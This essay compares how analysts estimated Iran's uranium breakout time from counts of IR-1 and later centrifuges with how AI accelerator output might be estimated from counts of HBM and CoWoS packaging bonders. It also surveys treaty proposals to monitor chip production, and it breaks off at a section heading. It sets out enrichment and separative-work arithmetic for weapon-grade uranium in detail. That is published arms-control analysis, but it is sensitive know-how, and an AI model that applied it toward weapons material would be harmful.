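# From centrifuge counts to breakout estimates: lessons for estimating AI chip output from packaging equipment

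## How a count of machines becomes an estimate of output

When a state or a company keeps its production secret, outsiders often estimate it from the machines. Factory equipment is bulky, comes from a small number of suppliers and stays in place for years, while the product may fit in a truck. An analyst can estimate how much a plant could produce in a year by multiplying the number of machines by the annual output of one machine.

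Iran's uranium enrichment programme is the best documented case. For most of the past two decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, counted the centrifuges in Iran's declared plants. Analysts used those counts to estimate how soon Iran could have the uranium for one bomb. Some of the estimates were wrong by a factor of two to ten. Inspectors also measured what the plants produced, so we can trace why.

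Analysts might also use the reasoning behind centrifuge estimates to estimate how many AI accelerators a country could build. An AI accelerator is a finished package of processor chips and memory that companies use to train or run AI models. Manufacturers join these parts on specialised machines in a late stage of production called advanced packaging. An analyst could start by counting those machines, a method called packaging-tool accounting.

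### Enrichment, cascades and tails

Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and a standard nuclear weapon needs about 90 percent.

The two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by weight. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and pipe it into a centrifuge, a tall cylinder that spins very fast. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall while the lighter ones stay nearer the axis, and the machine draws off two streams. Engineers call the incoming gas the feed, the enriched stream the product and the depleted stream the tails.

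A single centrifuge raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 only a little. That ratio is about 1 to 140 in natural uranium and 9 to 1 in uranium enriched to 90 percent, so it has to rise more than 1,200-fold. If each pass raised it by a fifth, the gas would need about 40 passes. Plants therefore pipe centrifuges together into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the output of the one before. They put many machines side by side in a stage because a single centrifuge handles very little gas.

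A centrifuge's output depends on how its operators run it. Barzashka and Oelrich describe two extremes in *Separation Theory*. A sealed centrifuge, with no gas entering or leaving, separates the isotopes most sharply but yields no product, while one with gas rushing through it yields plenty of product that is barely enriched. Operators look for a flow rate between these extremes, and a plant that misses it gets less output from the same number of machines.

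Operators also choose how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails. Stripping the feed down to 0.3 percent takes more work than stopping at 0.4 percent, but the plant then needs less feed for the same amount of product. An analyst who does not know this percentage has to assume one.

### The separative work unit

Kilograms of product make a poor measure of a plant's capacity, since a kilogram at 90 percent takes far more effort than a kilogram at 4 percent. Paul Dirac worked out a better measure in 1941. It gives every batch of uranium a value, equal to its mass times a function of x, the share of uranium-235 in it:

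V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and climbs as the material gets purer in either direction. Depleted uranium therefore has a high value too. That looks odd at first, but separation turns one mixed stream into two purer ones, and both count as achievements. The separative work is the value that comes out minus the value that went in. With P, W and F for the kilograms of product, tails and feed:

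Separative work = P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F)

The answer is in kilograms of separative work, which the industry calls separative work units (SWU). Dirac's approach defines V so that a centrifuge does the same separative work in an hour whatever the concentration of the gas inside it. One number, SWU per year, can therefore describe identical machines at the bottom and top of a cascade.

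Two balances fix the masses, as MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) shows. All the uranium that enters must leave, so F = P + W. The same holds for the uranium-235 alone, so F × x_F = P × x_P + W × x_W. Combining them gives the feed:

F = P × (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W)

Producing 1 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural feed, with tails of 0.4 percent, requires 288.1 kg of feed (0.896 / 0.00311) and leaves 287.1 kg of tails.

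| Stream | Mass (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | V(x) | Mass × V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.758 | 1.8 |
| Tails | 287.1 | 0.004 | 5.473 | 1,571.4 |
| Feed | 288.1 | 0.00711 | 4.869 | 1,402.7 |

Product plus tails minus feed gives 170.4 SWU. *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (Henderson, 2021) reports the same figure from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. Nearly all of the total comes from the difference between the tails and feed terms, which are both large, so a small change in the tails assay changes the result considerably. At 0.3 percent, the same kilogram takes 193 SWU.

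The formula describes an ideal cascade, which mixes two streams only when their concentrations match. Mixing streams of different concentrations undoes some of the separation. Real cascades do some of this mixing, so they need more machine time than the formula gives.

Barzashka and Oelrich warn that IAEA reports usually give quantities of UF6, while separative work should be calculated from the mass of uranium. Uranium makes up only 67.6 percent of the mass of UF6, so a centrifuge's rating in kilograms of UF6 is almost 50 percent higher than the same rating in kilograms of uranium. All SWU figures here refer to uranium.

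### From separative work to breakout time

The IAEA's measure of the material needed for one bomb is the significant quantity, which is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. At 170.4 SWU per kg, producing that much takes about 4,730 SWU, along with some 8 tonnes of natural uranium as feed.

Suppose it has 5,000 centrifuges of the IR-1 type, Iran's first-generation model, and each does 1 SWU a year, a round figure that analysts have disputed. The plant then does 5,000 SWU a year and reaches a significant quantity in 0.95 years, a little over eleven months. Analysts call this the breakout time: how long a state would need, once it had decided to go ahead, to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. In general form:

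Breakout time = (SWU for one significant quantity − SWU already in the stock) / (machines × SWU per machine per year × share running)

Each term on the right can be wrong independently of the others. The number of machines is often the best known, at least while inspectors have access. The share running is harder to estimate, because some of a plant's centrifuges may be idle or broken. If a fifth of the 5,000 machines were not running, the estimate would rise from eleven months to fourteen.

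The rate per machine is the largest potential source of error, because "rate" can mean two different numbers. The nominal rate is what a centrifuge should achieve in theory or at its best. The observed rate is the average that machines in a working plant achieved, which analysts calculate from measured output. If the observed rate were half the nominal rate, the true breakout time would be twice an estimate based on the nominal rate, even if the machine count were correct.

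The stock term matters because a state with partly enriched uranium has already done much of the enrichment work. Henderson gives the SWU per kilogram for three starting points, all with tails of 0.4 percent. The rest of the table is calculated from those figures and the balance equations.

| Starting material | SWU per kg at 90% | SWU for one significant quantity | Starting uranium needed | Time for 5,000 machines at 1 SWU a year |
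|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 170.42 | 4,734 | 8,000 kg | 11.4 months |
| 3.67% | 63.29 | 1,758 | 760 kg | 4.2 months |
| 19.75% | 17.70 | 492 | 129 kg | 1.2 months |

Uranium enriched to 3.67 percent already embodies about 63 percent of the separative work needed to reach 90 percent, and uranium at 19.75 percent embodies about 90 percent of that work. By the time uranium reaches 3.67 percent, the plant has discarded nine tenths of the material it would otherwise have to process, as the column of masses shows. The shorter times hold only if the state starts with enough of the richer material, so an estimate needs the size of the stock as well as its enrichment.

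Barzashka and Oelrich use an example to show how much the estimate can change while the machines stay the same. Their plant has a capacity of 109,000 SWU a year, enough to fuel one large power reactor. It could make the material for 20 bombs in a year from natural uranium, leaving tails of 0.3 percent, or for 52 from reactor fuel enriched to 3.3 percent. If the operators then let the tails rise to 1.2 percent, which wastes feed, it could make enough for 85.

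Breakout time has limits even when every term in the calculation is right. Henderson notes that such calculations assume perfect performance. They also cover only the production of the uranium. In *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, the Arms Control Association lists the remaining steps as converting the gas, making the metal core, assembling the other components and fitting the device to a missile. The association expects these steps to take several months or longer, and doubts that a state would take the risk for a single untested weapon. The association's points affect what a breakout estimate means for policy, but not the arithmetic that leads from machines to uranium.

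### How manufacturers package an accelerator

An accelerator combines logic dies, which do the computing, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on a base die. Chip factories, or fabs, make the logic dies, and memory companies make the HBM. Advanced packaging joins the two using bonders, the machines that place and attach chips.

Bonders are used at two points, the first of which is in making the memory. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how SK hynix, one of the three big HBM makers, builds a stack. The company etches vertical channels through the silicon and fills them with copper so that signals can pass from one die to the next. It adds wiring and tiny solder bumps, thins the wafers, stacks the dies, and tests each finished stack before it goes any further. Thinning makes the dies fragile and prone to warping. Applied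 Materials' *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* puts them at roughly one twenty-fifth the thickness of ordinary memory dies.

Memory makers have two main ways to bond the dies together. In thermal compression bonding with a film between the dies, the bonder presses each die down under heat. In mass reflow, the maker places all the dies first, melts the solder in one operation and then fills the gaps with a moulding material. According to ServeTheHome, the film method offers high productivity but tolerates warping poorly, and mass reflow works better with thin dies. A third method, hybrid bonding, uses no bumps and joins copper directly to copper. SK hynix presents it as the way to build stacks of 20 or more dies. Digital Today reports that all three memory makers are considering a phased move to hybrid bonding, and that cost is the main obstacle.

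The second use of bonders comes when the finished memory meets the logic. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC calls its main process for this CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Its engineers Hu, Liang and colleagues, in *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, describe the usual sequence:

1. A fab makes a silicon wafer with wiring and vertical connections already in it. This wafer will become the interposers, the thin layers through which the chips in a package talk to each other.
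2. Bonders set tested logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on the wafer, on solder bumps 30 to 60 micrometres apart.
3. Other machines fill the space under the chips and encase them in moulding compound.
4. A saw cuts the wafer into modules, one for each interposer.
5. The factory mounts each module on a substrate, the base that connects it to a circuit board, and adds a lid or a stiffening ring.

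The sequence varies between versions of the process. TSMC's *CoWoS* page lists three, with different interposers. CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon, and CoWoS-R uses layers of polymer and copper. CoWoS-L, in volume production since 2024, embeds small silicon bridges in a moulded layer, so the factory has to place the bridges before anything that goes on top of them. Hu and colleagues built a CoWoS-L test package with three logic dies, eight HBM stacks and more than ten bridges.

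Mounting the logic and memory on the interposer takes eleven placements, and the bridges add at least ten or so more. But the eight memory stacks have to be assembled first, and they contain 96 dies at twelve per stack, the height that ServeTheHome says SK hynix now has in production for its newest memory. A count of bonders in a memory plant therefore measures something different from a count of bonders in a packaging plant, and an analyst has to know whether a given machine is used for memory or for packaging.

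### The matching chain from tools to packages

For any one type of bonder the estimate has the same form as the centrifuge estimate:

Packages per year = machines × placements per machine per hour × hours run per year × share of packages that work / placements per package

| Step in the estimate | Centrifuges | Bonders |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst counts | Installed machines | Installed machines |
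| Rate per machine | SWU per year | Placements per hour |
| Allowance for idle time | Share of machines running | Hours run per year |
| Work required | SWU for one significant quantity | Placements for one package |
| What a stock can supply | Partly enriched uranium | Finished HBM stacks and logic dies |

An analyst who starts from the packaging plant's monthly wafer output replaces the first three rows with that figure and divides the wafers into packages instead.

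The work required per unit of output is less fixed for accelerators than for uranium. Producing a significant quantity of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, with given feed and tails, takes the same SWU in any country and any year, whereas placements per package change with the design. ServeTheHome reports that SK hynix is qualifying 16-die stacks to follow 12-die stacks. If the bonders worked at the same pace, a given set of machines would then produce a quarter fewer stacks. Packaging has no equivalent of the SWU for measuring different products on one scale.

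Bonding failures also compound. If each bond in a twelve-die stack succeeded 99 percent of the time, about 89 percent of stacks would have no failed bonds. With sixteen dies, the share would fall to 85 percent. Testing catches the bad stacks before they take up space on an interposer, but the bonder time used to make them is already lost.

Besides bonders, making HBM and joining it to logic takes machines for etching, deposition, polishing, thinning, moulding and testing, and the slowest step limits the output of the whole line. The bonders' capacity is therefore an upper limit on the plant's output, reached only if every other step keeps up. The centrifuges in a cascade, by contrast, all do the same job, and their capacities can be added together.

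Analysts may nonetheless find bonders easier to count than most of this equipment, since few companies make them and the trade press follows their orders. According to Digital Today, the Korean firm Hanmi Semiconductor had an effective monopoly on supplying thermal compression bonders to SK hynix until Hanwha Semitech recently entered the market. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) relayed a report that Hanmi had told its Chinese customers it would stop shipping to them. TrendForce also reported an order by SK hynix for seven machines from Hanmi's rival ASMPT. Scattered reports like these could inform an estimate, although an order does not show when a machine arrived or how it was used.

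### Who has proposed to monitor chip production

Several groups have drafted plans for international agreements that would limit the development of advanced AI, and most of the plans rely on tracking chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain why in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from Oxford. Building AI takes data, algorithms and computing hardware, and only the hardware is a physical asset that a state can readily place under controls that others can check.

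*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty with the most detailed text on production. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California that argues for halting work towards superintelligence. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of HBM and logic chip fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. It would track each new chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. Plants that could not be monitored would stop production. Members would need the consensus of the treaty's executive council to transfer chipmaking equipment to one another, because the equipment would keep producing chips for years after a state left the agreement.

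The same article would let the council cap annual chip production, because excess capacity "could enable rapid breakout from the Agreement", a concern taken directly from the nuclear case. Breakout here means a dash to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. Such a cap requires someone to be able to tell how much a set of factories can make. Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods to an annex that negotiators would still have to write.

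The two large verification reports of 2025 concentrate on how states use their chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led from the RAND Corporation, sets out six layers of verification, from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff. One of its subgoals is to confirm that no state has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. An independent estimate of production would help with this, because a total well above the number of declared chips would mean that some were missing.

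The potential gap is large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the remaining chips to China and the rest to a mix of smaller and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten also sorted the measures in eight proposals into categories. They list production tracking in both the Oxford and the RAND-led reports, and fab inspections in the Oxford report. They have no category for counting packaging tools. However, they suggest that tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips would strengthen controls on fabs if dangerous AI came to need less computing power.

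Other proposals come closer to an estimate of capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes inspections to check that fabs have the manufacturing capacity their owners claim. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes that inspectors check that a fab stays below a maximum number of chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could use a plant's floor area or its number of lithography machines, the tools that print circuits onto silicon, "to bound the number of chips". This is the same reasoning used to estimate output from centrifuge counts, though it applies to fabs and comes with no rate per machine.

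*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international register of critical equipment that includes packaging machines. The register's third tier covers hybrid bonders and the tools for making HBM and carrying out processes such as CoWoS. Owners would declare what they hold, and inspectors would look for undeclared transfers and mismatched inventories. The register is meant to prevent illicit production by tracking where equipment goes. A separate registry would cover production volumes, with chipmakers reporting their own figures and auditors checking them against factory logs and shipping documents.

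Governments have already had to decide which packaging machines matter. The export controls that the United States published in December 2024 extended to equipment for HBM and advanced packaging, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. But as of December 2026, no published proposal appears to use a count of bonders or other packaging tools to estimate how many accelerators a country can make.

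## Rating the IR-1 centrifuge, 2003 to 2010

In March 2003 Mark Hibbs, a reporter for the trade newsletters *NuclearFuel* and *Nucleonics Week*, cited official sources who put the output of Iran's IR-1 centrifuge at 7 to 15 SWU a year. By February 2010 most specialists who followed the programme had lowered their estimates for the same model to between 0.5 and 1 SWU a year. For a plant of 5,000 machines fed with natural uranium, the 2003 range implies a breakout time of three to seven weeks, and the 2010 range implies eleven to twenty-three months.

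The arms control analyst Joshua Pollack traced the decline in Arms Control Wonk's *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (2010), a blog post that lists 33 published estimates. He left out explicit repetitions and marked most figures as either nominal or "actual", his word for observed. Many of the estimates come from a few people. David Albright and his colleagues work at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington (the Institute, for short). Jeffrey Lewis writes for the same blog as Pollack, and Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka were at the Federation of American Scientists. A selection from the list:

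| Date | Author | Source of the figure | SWU a year | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Hibbs | Official sources | 7 to 15 | Observed |
| May 2003 | Hibbs | Data from Iran's atomic energy organisation | 6 to 7 | Observed |
| September 2003 | Albright and Hinderstein | Senior Western officials | 2 | Observed |
| March 2004 | Albright and Hinderstein | Senior IAEA officials | 3 | Nominal |
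| January 2005 | Hibbs | IAEA and Western governments | 2 | Nominal |
| April 2006 | Lewis | Iranian television interview | 2.3 | Observed |
| May 2006 | "Feynman" | Same interview | 1.46 | Observed |
| January 2008 | Garwin | Same interview | 1.36 | Observed |
| February 2009 | Persbo | Cascades at 27 to 36% of capacity | 0.59 to 0.79 | Observed |
| September 2009 | Oelrich and Barzashka | IAEA reports | 0.5 | Observed |
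| November 2009 | Albright and Brannan | IAEA reports | 1.0 to 1.5 | Observed |
| November 2009 | Albright and Brannan | Not stated | 3 | Nominal |
| February 2010 | Albright and Walrond | Multiple sources | 0.5 to 1.0 | Observed |

Between 2003 and early 2005, the estimates fell to 2 or 3 SWU as analysts worked out what kind of machine Iran had. After that, the nominal figures hardly moved. The Institute's was 3 SWU in both March 2004 and November 2009. The observed figures kept falling, so anyone who read the nominal and observed figures as one series would have thought experts were still changing their minds about the design.

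### Identifying the machine

IAEA inspectors had only just seen the IR-1 when Hibbs published his first figures. Pollack suggests that the inspectors were comparing it with more modern centrifuges, although its design went back to the 1960s. Lewis reproduced a chart by Marvin Miller of MIT in Arms Control Wonk's *More Fun With SWU* (2006). Miller gives 1 to 3 SWU for the Pakistani P-1, from which Iran copied the IR-1. He gives 5 for Pakistan's next model, the P-2, 10 for a Russian machine and 40 for a contemporary European one. Mistaking the IR-1 for a Russian-class machine would therefore produce an estimate in the middle of Hibbs's range. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Hibbs also derived 6 to 7 SWU from Iran's own data.

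Analysts next disagreed about which design the IR-1 came from. The Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs in the 1970s from Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment company, and later supplied Iran. In March 2004 the Institute reported that the IR-1 was a copy of a Urenco machine called the 4M, which had four aluminium rotor segments, as the IR-1 does, and produced about 3 SWU. In January 2005 Hibbs traced it instead to two early Dutch machines, the SNOR and the CNOR. The CNOR also produced about 3 SWU, but it had six segments contributing 0.5 SWU each, so a four-segment version would produce 2 SWU.

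Later work favours Hibbs. *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser, 2008) traces the P-1 to the SNOR and CNOR. It treats the 4M as the ancestor of a different Pakistani machine, probably with a steel rotor and an output of just under 12 SWU. Glaser's own model of the gas inside a P-1 gives a maximum of 2.5 SWU. Pollack's list also includes a calculation by Houston Wood, who used computer codes from the American centrifuge programme and got 2.1 to 2.2. If the true ceiling lies between 2 and 2.5, the Institute's 3 was too high by 20 to 50 percent. That error is small compared with the gap between any of these ceilings and the machines' actual output at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site.

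### The television interview of April 2006

In an interview on Iranian television in April 2006, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, gave figures for the 164-machine cascade that had just begun enriching uranium at the Natanz pilot plant, and for the much larger plant that Iran planned next to it. Analysts derived ratings between 1.36 and 2.7 SWU from this one interview.

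Lewis used the figures for the large plant. In the translation published as MEMRI's *Iranian Nuclear Energy Organization Head Reveals Details About Iran's Nuclear Project* (2006), Aghazadeh says that 48,000 centrifuges "can supply 30 tons of enriched uranium". Lewis took this as yearly output at 3.5 percent enrichment, with 10 kg of feed for each kilogram of product. The feed ratio fixes the tails:

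(10 × 0.00711 − 0.035) / 9 = 0.0040, or 0.4 percent

With those tails, a kilogram of product takes 3.64 SWU, so each machine does 3.64 × 30,000 / 48,000 = 2.3 SWU a year.

A physicist writing under the name Richard Feynman then pointed out that this could be Iran's goal for the machine and not its current performance. Lewis published the correction in Arms Control Wonk's *Iranian Centrifuge Developments* (2006). Aghazadeh had also said that the working cascade took in 70 grams an hour and yielded 7 grams of product. That is 613.2 kg of feed and 61.3 kg of product a year, from which "Feynman" calculated 240 SWU for the cascade and 1.46 per machine. But his formula and inputs give about 223 SWU, or 1.36 per machine. A rounding error of half a percent in the feed or tails term, each about 3,000 SWU, would explain the difference.

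Five days later Albright (2006), in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee three ratings in a footnote. He calculated 1.4 SWU from the cascade and 2.3 from the large plant, then raised the second figure to 2.7 by assuming tails of 0.3 percent. But with tails that low, a kilogram of product needs less than 8 kg of feed, which does not fit Aghazadeh's ratio of ten to one. Albright called 2.7 high for a P-1, though theoretically possible.

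In *When could Iran deliver a nuclear weapon?*, Garwin (2008) multiplied the working cascade's output by 18, the number of cascades then installed in the main plant, and got 1,105 kg of product a year. At 3.64 SWU per kilogram, this required 4,022 SWU, which he divided among 2,952 machines.

| Analyst | Figures used from the interview | Tails | SWU per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 30 tonnes a year from 48,000 machines | 0.4% | 2.3 |
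| "Feynman" | 70 g/h in and 7 g/h out, 164 machines | 0.4% | 1.46 |
| Albright | 70 g/h in and 7 g/h out, 164 machines | 0.4% | 1.4 |
| Albright | 30 tonnes a year from 48,000 machines | 0.4% | 2.3 |
| Albright | 30 tonnes a year from 48,000 machines | 0.3%, assumed | 2.7 |
| Garwin | 70 g/h in and 7 g/h out, 164 machines | 0.4% | 1.362 |

Even the lowest of these is not strictly an observed rate, because the analysts took the 70 grams an hour that Aghazadeh described as the cascade's maximum and multiplied it by all the hours in a year. Shire and Albright (2007), in *Iran's Centrifuges*, compared that maximum with the amounts of gas in IAEA reports. From August 2006 to February 2007 the pilot plant's cascades took in 100 kg, about 22 percent of what they could have consumed, which was equivalent to running for about five hours a day. Multiplying a bonder's best hourly rate by the hours in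 a year would likewise assume that it runs at that rate all year.

The choice of rating strongly affected the timelines. Albright had calculated 1.4 SWU a year per machine, but his scenario for a secret Iranian plant used 2.5 to 3. At that rate, 1,500 to 1,800 machines would supply the 4,500 SWU a year that he thought one bomb required, and Iran could assemble them in 15 to 18 months. At 1.4 SWU, Iran would have needed about 3,200 machines. At the 0.5 to 1.0 that the Institute accepted in 2010, it would have needed 4,500 to 9,000, and even 4,500 would have taken nearly four years to assemble at the pace he assumed. Albright labeled the scenario a worst case and warned that the real output might be lower, but its date for a first weapon, 2009, depended on an output that nobody had seen the machine achieve.

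### Missing units and unnamed officials

Garwin noticed that Aghazadeh had not said whether the 70 grams referred to uranium or to uranium hexafluoride. Garwin assumed uranium, while Shire and Albright took the figure to mean hexafluoride. On their reading, Garwin's calculation gives 0.92 SWU instead of 1.36. The lower figure is close to what the Institute calculated from inspection data four years after the interview.

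A rating quoted without its unit is ambiguous, because SWU can refer to uranium or to uranium hexafluoride, and the Washington Institute, a think tank, notes that both units are in use. The ratio between them is 1.47, so a machine rated at 2 SWU in uranium is rated at roughly 3 in hexafluoride. The same two figures appear in the dispute over the IR-1's ancestry. Pollack attributes that dispute to the choice of European model, and the published segment counts support him, but a reader with only the bare numbers could not have told whether the difference came from the model or the unit. Units do not explain the 2003 figures, since 7 to 15 SWU of hexafluoride would still be about 5 to 10 of uranium.

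Many of the early figures came from unnamed officials, so readers could not ask which unit they meant or whether they were describing a design or a working plant. Barzashka and Oelrich (2009), in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, complained that Albright's values of 2 to 3 SWU either had no reference or came from untraceable sources such as "senior IAEA officials", and that he consistently preferred them to lower values he had calculated himself. They were in a public dispute with the Institute over their own figure of 0.44 SWU, but the 2006 testimony supports their complaint. So does a November 2007 article in which Albright and Jacqueline Shire used 2 SWU because Pakistan was said to have reached it.

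Anonymous sourcing also makes it hard to know how many separate pieces of evidence there are. In Arms Control Wonk's *Estimating SWU with Expert Opinion* (2009), Pollack averaged the experts' estimates. He removed the nominal figures, kept one recent estimate from each remaining source and got a mean of 0.97 SWU, with a 95 percent range of 0.11 to 1.83. Averaging cancels errors only if they are independent, as Pollack acknowledged, and two of his six estimates came from Aghazadeh's interview. Without those two, the mean is 0.75. Pollack also observed that the estimates kept falling as data arrived, and he expected them to settle somewhat below his average.

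### When the estimates fell

The estimates dropped in bursts, which Pollack compares to share prices reacting to news, only more slowly. The first burst ran from mid-2003 into 2005, while Iran was starting to operate centrifuges at the pilot plant and analysts were working out which design the machine came from. Another followed Aghazadeh's interview in 2006 and took the observed figures below 2 SWU. The estimates fell again after the main plant at Natanz began enriching uranium in 2007 and the IAEA started reporting its output. In late 2009 several analysts worked directly from the accumulated IAEA reports, and the figures fell below 1 SWU.

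Pollack also found that a newcomer was usually the first to publish a lower estimate. Albright and Corey Hinderstein did so in 2003 and 2004, Lewis and "Feynman" in 2006, and Oelrich and Barzashka in 2009. Pollack later corrected the last example, because Andreas Persbo had published an equivalent figure seven months earlier. Persbo gave it as a percentage of a nominal 2.2 SWU, and Pollack thinks readers may have missed it for that reason.

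There are only three or four cases, and Pollack does not say why newcomers moved first. Barzashka and Oelrich accused the Institute of dismissing low values because they conflicted with its earlier assessments. But the Institute had led the first reduction, so a general preference for high numbers was not what held it back in 2009. Analysts may find it easier to adopt a new rating when none of their own earlier breakout estimates depends on the old one.

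Analysts also had good reason to hesitate over a poor observed rate, because it could improve. Albright and Walrond (2010), in *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program*, found that the average at Natanz had risen from about 0.6 to 0.9 SWU between two reporting periods, although Iran was feeding fewer machines. They cautioned that one good period did not establish a trend. Still, an analyst who bases a forecast on the rate observed at a plant over a particular period is assuming that the operators will get no better.

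By then the experts' ranges largely overlapped, and Pollack announced a truce in what he called the "SWU Wars" in *Consensus Emerges on Iran's Centrifuges* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). The nominal rating remained unsettled, and the Institute's own range ran from 1.60 to 3.76. Any statement of performance as a percentage therefore depended on the rating chosen. In July 2010 the *Financial Times* quoted Oelrich as saying that Iran's centrifuges worked at 20 percent efficiency. Albright, Brannan and Stricker replied in *What is Iran's competence in operating centrifuges?* (2010) that the figure was 45 to 66 percent, dividing an observed 0.9 SWU by an Iranian target of 1.36 to 2. They would have got 30 percent if they had used 3 SWU, the nominal rating the Institute had given eight months before.

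### The IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6

Iran's later centrifuges can be used to test whether the pattern was limited to the IR-1. The IR-2m and IR-4 are based on Pakistan's P-2 and use carbon fibre in their rotors, which can therefore spin faster than aluminium ones. The IR-6 is wider and was designed in Iran. In a speech when Natanz had about 7,000 centrifuges installed, Aghazadeh announced new machines with a separative work of "five or six", according to MEMRI's *Iranian President Ahmadinejad and Nuclear Program Chief Aghazadeh Give Details Nuclear Plan*. In February 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that the new generation had five times the capacity of the current one. He could have meant anything from 2.5 SWU (five times the bottom of the IR-1's observed range) to 11.5 SWU (five times the 2.3 implied for the large plant).

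Voûte and Lincy (2021), in *Beyond the IR-1*, collected the later official claims of 6 SWU for the IR-2m and IR-4 and 10 SWU for the IR-6. The Institute's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021) estimated what each achieves on average in a full cascade of 160 to 170 machines. The Institute's *A Note on Iran's Enrichment Claims* gives a measurement of less than 7 SWU for an IR-6 running alone.

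| Machine | Official claim | Theoretical, design or single-machine value | Estimated average in a cascade | Cascade average as share of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 2.3, implied in 2006 | 2.1 to 2.5, calculated for the P-1 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 22 to 43% |
| IR-2m | 6 | 5 to 6, for the P-2 | 3.67 | 61% |
| IR-4 | 6 | 5 to 6, for the P-2 | 3.3 | 55% |
| IR-6 | 10 | Under 7, measured singly | About 5.25 | 53% |

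The order is the same for all four machines, with the cascade average lowest, although the advanced models come closer to their claimed performance than the IR-1 did. The Institute attributes the shortfall to inefficiencies in running large cascades. It expects even lower averages when centrifuges break or when Iran makes highly enriched uranium.

Differing units may again explain part of the gap. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) says in a footnote that some official claims may refer to hexafluoride rather than uranium. If so, the claimed 10 SWU for the IR-6 is about 6.8 in uranium, which agrees well with the single-machine measurement. The claimed 6 for the IR-2m would become 4.1, not far above its cascade average. But the IR-2m figure may not need converting, since Glaser gives 5 to 6 SWU for the P-2 based on European and Pakistani evidence rather than Iran's claim.

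By 2021 analysts had learned to discount the nominal figures, but by different amounts. Voûte and Lincy calculated that 3,000 IR-6 centrifuges running at 80 percent of nominal capacity could make the uranium for five warheads in ten months. If nominal means Iran's claimed 10 SWU, the same work would take about fifteen months at the Institute's cascade average. Iran Watch's 2025 table lists the IR-6 at 6 to 10 SWU, the upper end being Iran's official claim, and the IR-2m and IR-4 at about 4 to 5, based on the P-2. Only its figure for the IR-1, about 0.8, comes from measured output.

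Iran Watch estimated that 5,666 IR-2m, 2,489 IR-4 and 2,552 IR-6 centrifuges were accumulating enriched uranium in late May 2025. Those machines would have a capacity of about 74,000 SWU a year at the official ratings, but about 42,000 at the Institute's cascade averages.

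## Natanz and Fordow, 2009 to 2011: two readings of the same inspection data

In autumn 2009, the observed rate of the IR-1 began to matter for a second plant. On 21 September, Iran told the IAEA that it was building an enrichment plant near Qom, and four days later Western leaders accused it of hiding the site. Inspectors visited the plant, Fordow, in late October. They found mounting pads and pipes for sixteen cascades, enough for about 3,000 machines, but no centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). Iran said it planned to install IR-1s and start the plant in 2011.

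Two pairs of analysts used the IAEA's reports on Natanz to estimate how long 3,000 IR-1s would need to make the uranium for one bomb, starting from natural uranium. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Oelrich and Barzashka of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimated about four years. A week later, Albright and Brannan (2009), writing for the Institute in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, estimated roughly one year.

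The difference affected how people interpreted Iran's motives. A secret plant that needed one year would have been a practical route to a bomb, but the FAS analysts argued that one that needed four years was too small to be much use for weapons and made most sense as one of several planned plants. US officials had said that Fordow was the right size for "a bomb or two a year", and Albright and Brannan pointed out that their own estimate was similar. Barzashka and Oelrich replied that the officials had not said what feed or what kind of weapon they had in mind, so nobody could check the calculation.

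### Deriving a rate from a material balance

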